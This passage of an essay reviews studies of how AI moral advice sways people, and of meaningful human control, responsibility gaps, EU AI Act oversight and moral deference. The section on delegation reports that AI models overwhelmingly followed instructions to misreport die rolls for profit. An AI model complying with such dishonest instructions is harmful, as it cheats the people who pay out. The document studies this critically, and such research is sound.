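Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release. They asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, and they kept three of each kind. Each participant read one answer before judging a trolley dilemma, which involved either diverting the trolley or pushing a stranger off a bridge. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

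The researchers recruited 1,851 people in the United States and analysed the responses of the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who had read an argument against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's view. Telling people that the adviser was a chatbot made little difference.

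Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. Yet participants' answers about what they would have thought without advice differed between the groups nearly as much as their real judgements did, which suggests that they could not discount the advice. Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have judged the same without it.

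The experiment had no group without advice, so it shows the gap between the two kinds of advice but not how far each moved people from their own view. It also left out 59 per cent of those recruited. People who could not remember the advice were probably less affected by it, so the effect on everyone recruited may be smaller.

Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement, partly because its advice was inconsistent. Newer chatbots may well be more consistent, but this would not remove the problem, because consistent advice can shift a whole profession's judgement without anyone noticing. Suppose 1,000 doctors are split evenly between options A and B, and advice changes the minds of one in ten doctors who disagree with it. If half the doctors receive advice for A and half for B, about 25 move each way and the split stays even. If every doctor receives advice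 for A, 50 move to A and the split becomes 550 to 450.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two later studies, with 1,925 participants in total, which confirm that advice influences people. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but had less effect on decisions driven by negative emotions. People with a strong fear of being wrong followed both kinds of advice more, regardless of how much they trusted AI.

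*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies that compared advice from an AI with advice from a person. The first used nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to respect a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, made people more likely to do so, but advice to choose the best overall outcome had little effect. In the second, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice changed people's decisions. In the third, participants received advice from an AI and a person at the same time. When the two disagreed, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed rather than who gave it.

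The fourth study is relevant to the "answer first" design, which helped people catch an AI's mistakes about meals. Participants made a moral decision, received advice and then decided again. They changed their minds much more often when the advice opposed their first decision, so answering first doesn't stop advice from influencing moral decisions. Wolff concludes that people use advice to save effort. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if good arguments had persuaded them.

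### Whether the adviser is a machine

Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in any of the four studies, but an earlier experiment did find one. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) gave participants a series of drone missions with realistically uncertain outcomes, in which the aim was either to rescue people or to limit casualties in a military operation. A human or AI expert either advised the participant, who then decided, or made a decision that the participant could veto.

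Participants considered the human expert more morally trustworthy than the AI but less capable. They accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's, increasingly so over successive missions. They also held the AI less responsible than the human expert. Participants thus more often followed the adviser they trusted less morally, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys that only ask people whether they would trust a machine with moral questions. The researchers had chosen advice that would not seem clearly wrong. This made the missions realistic as moral dilemmas, but without clearly wrong advice to accept or reject, it is impossible to tell whether participants relied on the AI too much.

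Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, show in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* that the reasons attached to advice matter. They randomly divided 165 people into four groups, each of which answered 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard a researcher play recordings in a robotic voice, which they believed were an AI's answers. For one of these groups, the recordings also gave a sentence or two of reasoning, such as an appeal to minimising harm. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against common moral opinion.

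The researchers scored how far each person's answers departed from a predicted answer and treated a lower score as more conformity. They also compared what people said aloud with what they wrote on a private form.

| Source of the scripted answers | Average distance (lower = more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from written ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56 |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6 |
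| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8 |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers. The last column suggests that the AI's reasons also influenced people in a different way. People often agreed with the actors aloud but disagreed privately, while those who heard the AI's reasons wrote down nearly the same answers they gave aloud. In interviews, some of them described the AI as a guide but still felt the decision was their own, much like the participants who told Krügel and colleagues that the advice had made no difference.

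The paper is unclear on two important points. It says the predicted answers came from the control group, which heard no advice, but staying close to those answers would mean less conformity. It also describes the scripted answers as following moral rules, while its discussion suggests that the AI moved people towards weighing outcomes. The finding that giving reasons adds influence needs to be repeated with a clearer score. It would fit Wolff's results, though, since Wolff's advisers also gave reasons and the AI was as persuasive as the person.

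### Advice that people rate highly

Some researchers ask whether people think an AI's advice is good, rather than whether it changes their minds. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, without revealing who had written them. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by people. But university students wrote the human explanations, so the comparison was not a demanding one.

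*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The researchers asked 900 people to rate the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated the AI's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

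In the preprint, as quoted in Scientific American, the researchers wrote that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings support only the narrower claim that readers *judged* the advice to be at least as good as an expert's. This again applies the standard of acceptance, and the raters were not living with the dilemmas themselves. Appiah may also have sacrificed some clarity to entertain his column's readers.

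Writing style may explain part of the result. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that people rate the models' moral reasoning more highly because of how the models write. One remedy is to match the styles. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* did this by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before comparing the two on 20 dilemmas.

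Still, ratings like these can indicate whether readers would notice bad advice. If they cannot find fault with an AI's moral advice even when they compare it with a philosopher's, they are unlikely to reject bad advice that is equally well written.

### Better reasoning or only different answers

Whether an adviser changes a doctor's decision doesn't show whether it improves the doctor's reasoning. The experiments on individual advice recorded people's answers and what they thought of the adviser. A study of group discussion measured the reasoning separately.

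Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, recruited 217 university students to discuss whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, save ten pedestrians by sacrificing the passenger, or choose at random. Each student decided individually, discussed the question online for ten minutes in a group of three, and then decided again. Some groups were all students, while in others the third member was an AI based on GPT-5 that pretended to be a student. The AI was either supportive and looked for agreement, or contrarian and questioned what the others said. Only about a quarter of the students grouped with an AI realised it.

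Two trained coders marked whether each claim in the discussions came with a reason or a qualification, such as "in some cases". The table shows the average share of such claims and the estimated chance that a student changed their decision.

| Group | Claims with a reason or qualification (%) | Chance of a changed decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | 76 | 17 |
| Two students and a supportive AI | 86 | 21 |
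| Two students and a contrarian AI | 77 | 30 |

The supportive AI raised the quality of argument by this measure, and the difference from the all-student groups was statistically significant, but the contrarian AI did not raise it. The differences in the last column could be due to chance. The best predictor of whether students changed their minds was their first choice, and those who had initially chosen at random were the most likely to change. The evidence that the AI teammate affected how students argued is therefore clearer than the evidence that it affected what they decided, which is roughly the reverse of what the studies of direct advice found.

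The improvement may not last, because students who had talked with an AI did not give reliably more complex justifications than the others when they explained their final decisions alone. Discussions with an AI also moved between moral themes less, which could mean that the students were more focused or that they settled on a view too soon. The groups also differed in that students with an AI had only one other student to talk to.

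Counting reasons also doesn't measure how good they are. "B should get the kidney because B's family gives money to the hospital" would score higher than "B should get the kidney" because it includes a reason, even though the reason is a bad one. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a remark by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that has a similar warning for advisers in general, that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to use it to become more capable.

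A better test would measure whether people can tell good advice from bad. Suppose 200 doctors first choose patient A over patient B for a kidney. Half of them then learn from an adviser that B waited so long because the hospital lost a letter. The other half read an equally polished paragraph that recommends B without giving any relevant reason. If 30 doctors in the first group and 28 in the second switch to B, the advice is working mainly through its confidence and style. If 30 switch in the first group and only 5 in the second, most of those who switched in the first group were responding to the reason. To run this test, researchers would only have to agree that the second paragraph contains no relevant reason, not on who should get the kidney. A month later, they could give the same doctors new cases without the adviser and see whether they ask about lost letters themselves.

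## Human control and responsibility when a decision is shared

One harm Poszler and Lange list is that nobody can properly answer to the patient who went without a kidney. A hospital might try to prevent this by having a doctor sign every decision, but a doctor can sign without reading. Holding the doctor responsible would be fair only if the doctor had some control over the decision, so it matters what control requires.

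### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted people to remain in control of decisions to kill. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle before anyone had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

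Tracking means that the system, including the people who operate it, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is whether the outcome would have changed if those reasons, or the facts behind them, had been different. A good record does not show that a system meets this condition. For example, one image program classified its pictures of wolves and huskies correctly, but it relied on snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

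Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The idea comes from philosophical work on responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility for the crash back to the decision to drink before driving.

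On this account, a person can be in the loop without having control. Someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, lacks the information and options to influence much. Control also does not always require someone to be present. A commander who understands a weapon and uses it only where it behaves as intended may control it without approving each shot.

Human control doesn't make a decision right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage. They count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame.

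The conditions do not specify whose reasons a system should track. A program that ranks kidney patients by weights learned from a panel of doctors tracks the panel's reasons. But if patient B waited so long because of the lost referral letter, B may object that the program ignores the relevant reason, the hospital's mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about which values a system should follow may also disagree about whether it satisfies the tracking condition. So when people dispute the moral question, they can also dispute whether the hospital has meaningful control of its program.

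### A clerk with 400 cases a day

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office has to approve a program's recommendations to stop payments to people who missed an appointment. The clerk gets 400 recommendations a day and has about a minute for each. The office's rule is that anyone who was in hospital at the time keeps their payment.

To test tracking, the office could add 20 invented files to the pile, each with a hospital letter, and count how many payments it stops. If the program takes account of the letters and the office stops none of the payments, the office tracks this reason, even if the clerk approves everything unread. If the program ignores the letters and the clerk notices only five of them, the office fails the test, although a person approved every case. Five might be a good result for a clerk with a minute per file. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems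 with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, made a similar point about Gmail's spam protection, noting that the human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

The clerk might still feel in control, because the program stops exactly those payments that the clerk agrees to stop. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains why this can mislead. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, such as the intention to send a particular draft now, from distal reasons, which are broader and further from the action. A system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and fail to track the distal ones. In the benefits office, the program follows the clerk's intention to clear this file, but not the clerk's wish that people who are entitled to help should get it.

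The office probably fails on tracing too, because the necessary understanding is split between the clerk and the programmers, and no single person has all of it. The clerk knows that an angry family may blame them, but has never seen the program's error rate. The programmers know that the program cannot read hospital letters, but assume that the clerk will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in the army, between programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

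The office could fix this problem without changing the clerk's job. Its director could study the test results, decide whether the program is good enough to use, and publicly answer for that decision. The director would then satisfy the tracing condition, and the clerk's signature would play no part in meeting it.

### When nobody is responsible, and when the wrong person is blamed

Andreas Matthias named the problem of missing responsibility in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, since the manual lets the operator predict its behaviour. If the machine is faulty, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias argues that this breaks down for machines that keep learning while in use. In one example, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for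 half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could not have predicted this.

Matthias argues against relying on an expert to check every output. One example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Matthias points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check its work. This is less true now that hospitals also use such programs alongside their own experts. But Matthias adds that some machines work too fast for people to check, or have information the operator lacks, and those points still hold.

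The unpredictability of errors is a less convincing reason to conclude that nobody is responsible. If the benefits office knows that 5 in 100 recommendations are wrong, it has chosen to accept those errors, even though it cannot say which five they will be. A drunk driver is likewise responsible without knowing in advance whom the car will hit. Matthias anticipates part of this reply and answers that a statistic does not help to assign responsibility, because it is no guarantee against errors. That seems right about a single error, which nobody chose, but it is a poor defence of the decision to use the program. A responsibility gap is more plausible when nobody could have foreseen the *kind* of error, or when the relevant knowledge is divided between people, as it is in the benefits office.

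*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The public may still blame someone, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about the people who are blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

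Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators did make the mistake, but others had created the conditions for it. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known about the clogged filters that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

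Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The driver was partly at fault, but may still have carried more than a fair share of the blame.

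How much blame people assign to an overseer may depend on what the overseer was able to do. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions open to an overseer significantly affected how responsible participants considered the overseer and the system, but not how responsible they considered the developer. If this holds outside the laboratory, developers who decide how many actions an overseer can take also influence how much blame the overseer receives, without significantly changing how much they receive themselves.

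### Nurses, beds and three kinds of assistant

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues asked experienced ambulance nurses to play the doctor in a simulated pandemic. Patients kept arriving, and the nurses had to send each one home, to a ward or to intensive care. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The nurses first worked alone and then with three different AI assistants.

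The first assistant only gave advice, based on what ten non-experts had chosen for the same patients. The second made the ordinary decisions and passed the morally difficult ones to the nurse. The third made all the decisions while the nurse supervised. Before using the second assistant, each nurse answered a questionnaire about whether to prioritise patients by age, profession, gender and family situation, and the second and third assistants used the answers.

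They combined the answers with medical need in a score. Severe symptoms counted 3, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1. Each of the four priorities then added or subtracted 0.25, and a patient needed 2.5 for intensive care. A patient with average symptoms who was favoured on all four priorities would score 3 and get an intensive care bed, while a severely ill patient who was disfavoured on all four would score 2 and go to the ward. Probably not every nurse who answered the questions intended that outcome. When two patients with equal scores needed the last bed, the second assistant left the choice to the nurse. The third gave the bed to the first patient, a rule that the questionnaire had not asked about.

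The nurses found the simulation believable. They felt in control of the team's moral behaviour when they could quickly see the consequences, and felt less control and responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the assistants' explanations during the task, though afterwards they called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the assistant may explain why the nurses used the explanations so little.

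This exploratory study relied mainly on interviews and measured whether the nurses *felt* in control. People can feel in control when they are not, or feel they lack control when they have it, as the clerk's case shows. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore treat the feeling as only one of three measures, along with whether the team follows ethical guidelines and whether its behaviour fits the person's own values. But the finding about delay is worrying for the kidney decision, whose consequences take years to appear, and for any arrangement in which people state their values in advance and a machine applies them later.

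### Asking a machine to cheat

How people give instructions when they delegate a task can affect how honest they are. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a well-tested game in which participants privately see ten rolls of a die and report the results. They earn one cent for a reported 1, two for a 2, and so on. An honest participant earns about 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a 6 earns 60.

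Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a program by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The table shows how many of the 597 participants in the first experiment chose complete honesty.

| Who reports, and how | Honest participants (%) |
|---|---|
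| The person | 95 |
| A program following the person's rules | about 75 |
| A program trained on data the person chose | about 50 |
| A program with a goal set on a dial | about 15 |

The less precisely people had to state what the program should do, the more they cheated. Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral cost of seeing oneself as dishonest, which is lower for someone who only turns a dial towards profit than for someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6". The comparison is a little unfair to people who used the dial, because moving it even one notch from full accuracy counted as cheating. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, and in a second experiment where people could choose whether to delegate.

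In a further experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. There was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. When the instructions called for full cheating, the AI models overwhelmingly complied, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to follow instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective kind, a strongly worded ban specific to the task, is also the hardest to apply widely. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates probably don't describe current systems.

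On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a program that cheats because its user set its dial to favour profit may well be under meaningful human control. It tracks the user's reason, and the user should be able to foresee the result. But with the dial, the user doesn't have to admit that reason. Similarly, a hospital manager who sets a program's goal to "maximise successful transplants" might never have to write down that frail patients should wait longer.

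### Whether advice from a machine is an excuse

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied how people judge someone who acted on advice. Decision-makers could take 100 points, worth real money, for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended one option or the other. Then 633 Americans learned what the decision-makers had been advised and what they had chosen, and could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish them. Each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

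| Advice before the selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| To be selfish | 4.34 |
| To be generous | 6.12 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it. Whether the advice came from a person or a machine made no detectable difference. After selfish advice, for example, evaluators spent 4.35 points when a person had written it and 4.33 when the AI had.

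Evaluators did hold selfish decision-makers slightly more responsible when they followed an AI adviser than when they followed a human one, but they didn't punish them more. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), the average score was 35.7 with AI advice and 37.8 with human advice. Leib and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

These results suggest that "the computer advised it" is a partial excuse, about as good as "a colleague advised it". They may not apply to the benefits office, because the evaluators never read the advice and could not punish the adviser, and the decision-makers had a simple choice with no time pressure. A clerk whose employer expects 400 approvals a day has a much better excuse than a participant who read a paragraph arguing for selfishness.

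### Rules that rely on an overseer

Many laws and policies respond to these problems by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. The policies expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people are mostly unable to do. By assuming that people can, they also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid answering for the harm.

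The first claim, that people cannot oversee algorithms, is too strong. Green discusses the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the wrong risk scores a program showed them. Overseers can also improve, for instance when they have to think before they see the machine's answer. It would be fairer to say that people's ability to oversee algorithms varies a great deal and that most policies don't require anyone to measure it.

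Green's second claim also helps answer the defense of these rules that a poor overseer is better than none. The promise of oversight can lead an office to adopt a program it would otherwise reject, so the right comparison may be with how the office worked before. Suppose the benefits office made 8 mistakes a day when it decided every case by hand. It would never have accepted a program that makes 20, but it agreed to one because a clerk would check the results. If the clerk catches five, five families keep their money, but the office now makes 15 mistakes a day instead of 8.

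Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved these justifications through a democratic process. In the benefits office, the 20 invented files would be part of the evidence. The proposal puts the burden on the people who choose the system, who are also the most likely to satisfy the tracing condition. However, the process would take time and money, and an approval could go out of date whenever the program or the clerk's workload changed.

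### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the best-known duty of this kind. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that help decide who receives public benefits or that rank patients for emergency care. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

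As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the Act requires overseers to be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias (the Act's term for overreliance), interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

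These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

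Article 14 covers much of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for. An overseer who understands the system's limits partly meets their tracing condition, and one who can reverse its output may help it to track human reasons. But the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers have to catch. The benefits office could train its clerk, warn them about automation bias and provide a stop button, yet still give them only one minute per file. A strict regulator could say that such oversight is not "effective", but Green's argument gives us reason to fear that a lenient one would accept the training certificate and the button.

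### The strike on a school in Minab

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and the idea of meaningful human control began in the military debate. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which started on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

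Accounts of what went wrong differ. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports citing US officials that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, and had said that a human makes the final decision.

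These statements are compatible. Software can work as designed on old data, a person can approve the result, and the strike can still hit a school. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on this target.

Tracking depends on whether the fact that the building was a school could have stopped the strike. If the data were out of date and no one acted on the warnings, as the press reported, it could not have, however many people approved the target. Tracing depends on whether anyone both knew how old the data might be and understood that they would have to answer for the strike. That person could have been whoever decided that the data were good enough for targeting at that speed, not necessarily whoever gave the final approval.

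Outsiders cannot settle either question without the Pentagon's findings. If the Pentagon blames only the last person who approved the target, it will matter whether that person had received the warnings, knew the date of the intelligence and had enough time to refuse. If not, that person would be in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island.

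## Whether people should keep a share of moral decisions if machines judge better

Much of the case for human control rests on the mistakes that machines make. But suppose an AI made fewer moral mistakes than people. A hospital might compare its kidney committee with the AI by one of the four standards for a good moral answer, which is whether the doctors still endorse a decision after careful reflection. In this example, 80 of 100 decisions pass when the committee decides alone and 92 pass when the AI does. When the committee sees the AI's choice and can override it, 86 pass, because the doctors correct some of the AI's mistakes but add more of their own.

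These figures are invented. If they were true, the hybrid would do better than the committee but worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues predict a similar pattern for ordinary accuracy if AI improves and people do not learn to use it better.

Someone who wants a hospital committee to stay involved even if a machine judges better might value human participation for its results, for example because patients supply missing facts or because somebody can still notice mistakes. Or they might value it for itself, as parents want to bring up their own children even if a professional would do it better. One way to tell is to ask whether they would still want people to take part if it improved nothing. If only the results matter, the hospital can look for a cheaper way to get them. Someone who values participation for itself has to say how much worse the decisions may be, and who should bear the consequences.

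### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because another judge holds it, without seeing the reasons for it. The philosophers Alison Hills and Sarah McGrath both wrote about what is wrong with it in 2009, Hills in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and McGrath in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). The argument runs as follows:

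1. Acting well in the full sense means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who does the right thing only because a better judge recommended it does not act for those reasons.
3. So a person who defers, even to a judge who is always right, falls short of acting well.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, starts from Kant's example of two shopkeepers who give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who means well but gives the right change only because somebody said it was right. This action is also right but lacks moral worth.

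Hills thinks this shopkeeper lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. People who have it can explain in their own words why something is right. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. Suppose the AI gives the kidney to patient B because the hospital lost B's referral letter. Unlike a doctor who knows only that the AI chose B, a doctor who understands this reason can tell that a patient whose test results the hospital lost has a similar claim, and that a patient who postponed their own tests does not.

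Some philosophers think there is nothing wrong with deference itself. Hills reports Sliwa's view that the usual examples are misleading because they involve people who are ignorant of basic moral truths, who trust an informant on a question too controversial for anyone to be reliable about, or who seem to be avoiding responsibility. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces our suspicion of deference to cases where people defer to someone who judges no better than they do. The imaginary AI is reliable on controversial questions and judges better than its users, so if following it still seems wrong, neither explanation is enough.

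Another explanation is that we simply have a cultural preference for making up our own minds. *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (McGrath, 2026) attributes this view to Williamson, rejects it, and defends the argument about acting for the right reasons.

The most serious objection is that, even if the whole argument is right, patients bear the consequences when doctors act on reasons they understand. If the committee can override the AI, six more decisions in 100 go wrong. A patient wrongly refused a kidney is no better off because the doctor thought hard. *Moral Deference* argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required and even admirable.

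A defender of understanding can reply that the doctors may be able to follow the AI and still gain understanding. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that people who don't know the right answer have no understanding to lose by accepting it from a reliable source, and they can work out the reasons later. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* adds that being told something can itself produce understanding if the exchange is cooperative. The hospital could therefore follow the AI's decision first, and the committee could go through the reasons for it afterwards. This reply is persuasive, but it gives up the claim that people should have the final say, because it supports studying the AI's decisions rather than overruling them.

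### A say in the decision and a way to contest it

People may also object to an AI's decision because they had no part in it. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. A public decision is legitimate if it has rightful authority over the people it binds. Danaher argues:

1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
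2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.
3. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher defends the first premise by saying that good outcomes are not enough. If they were, officials could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made verdicts more accurate. Fair procedures are not enough either, since a respectful process might reliably lead to terrible results. The AI's better judgement therefore counts in its favour but is not decisive.

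To support the second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each product on whatever shelf has space. Everyone understands the purpose, but workers cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that government could come to work the same way, and thinks people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know that it usually gets good results. On this view, kidney patients should at least know that waiting time counts, and roughly how much.

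Critics reply that human institutions are hard to understand too. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that criminal procedure can baffle a defendant as much as an algorithm can. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. But a hospital that uses an AI still has duties to its patients, even if the AI has none.

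Danaher's argument also gives little support to hybrid decisions. Human review is impossible if nobody can interpret the system, and if only experts can, power passes to them. Danaher also doubts that giving everyone an AI partner would help. In computer-assisted chess, top players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the program too often. If the partnership works only when people defer to the machine, they have little say in the decision.

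European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. The hardest case for this view is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that we should count all of a system's errors, including those that human reviewers add. Human officials also do not always treat claimants with more dignity than machines do, since they may be hurried or hostile, and some claimants might prefer an impersonal machine. Huq instead suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which here mainly means one that uses sound data and meets common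 performance standards.

Huq excludes decisions with an ethical component, "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". The imaginary AI meets that condition, but Huq's reasoning also depends on counting errors, and patient A may object to how the hospital counts them. A might accept that the AI applied the hospital's values perfectly and still think that those values give too much weight to waiting. The AI's high score does not resolve this complaint, because it is based on the standard that A rejects.

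For this reason, a right to contest a decision may matter more than a right to have a person make it. Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose such a right, modelled on due process, in *The Right to Contest AI*. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and that the law should protect human agency in other ways.

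Suppose B complains that the hospital's file omits the lost letter. Staff can check the fact, add it and run the case again without overruling the AI. If A complains that waiting counts for too much, a committee can hear the argument and, if it agrees, change the weight for all future patients. The committee might change it for the worse, but people would have a say on the values they disagree about without overriding the AI case by case.

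### Insurance against a machine with the wrong values

A hospital would have to rely on evidence that an AI judges better, and that evidence might be misleading, whereas a thought experiment can just assume it. According to the argument from insurance, the AI's values might be wrong in ways its tests do not reveal, and people who have stopped making moral decisions might lose the skill to notice. A hospital should therefore keep people in practice, even if this makes its decisions slightly worse for now.

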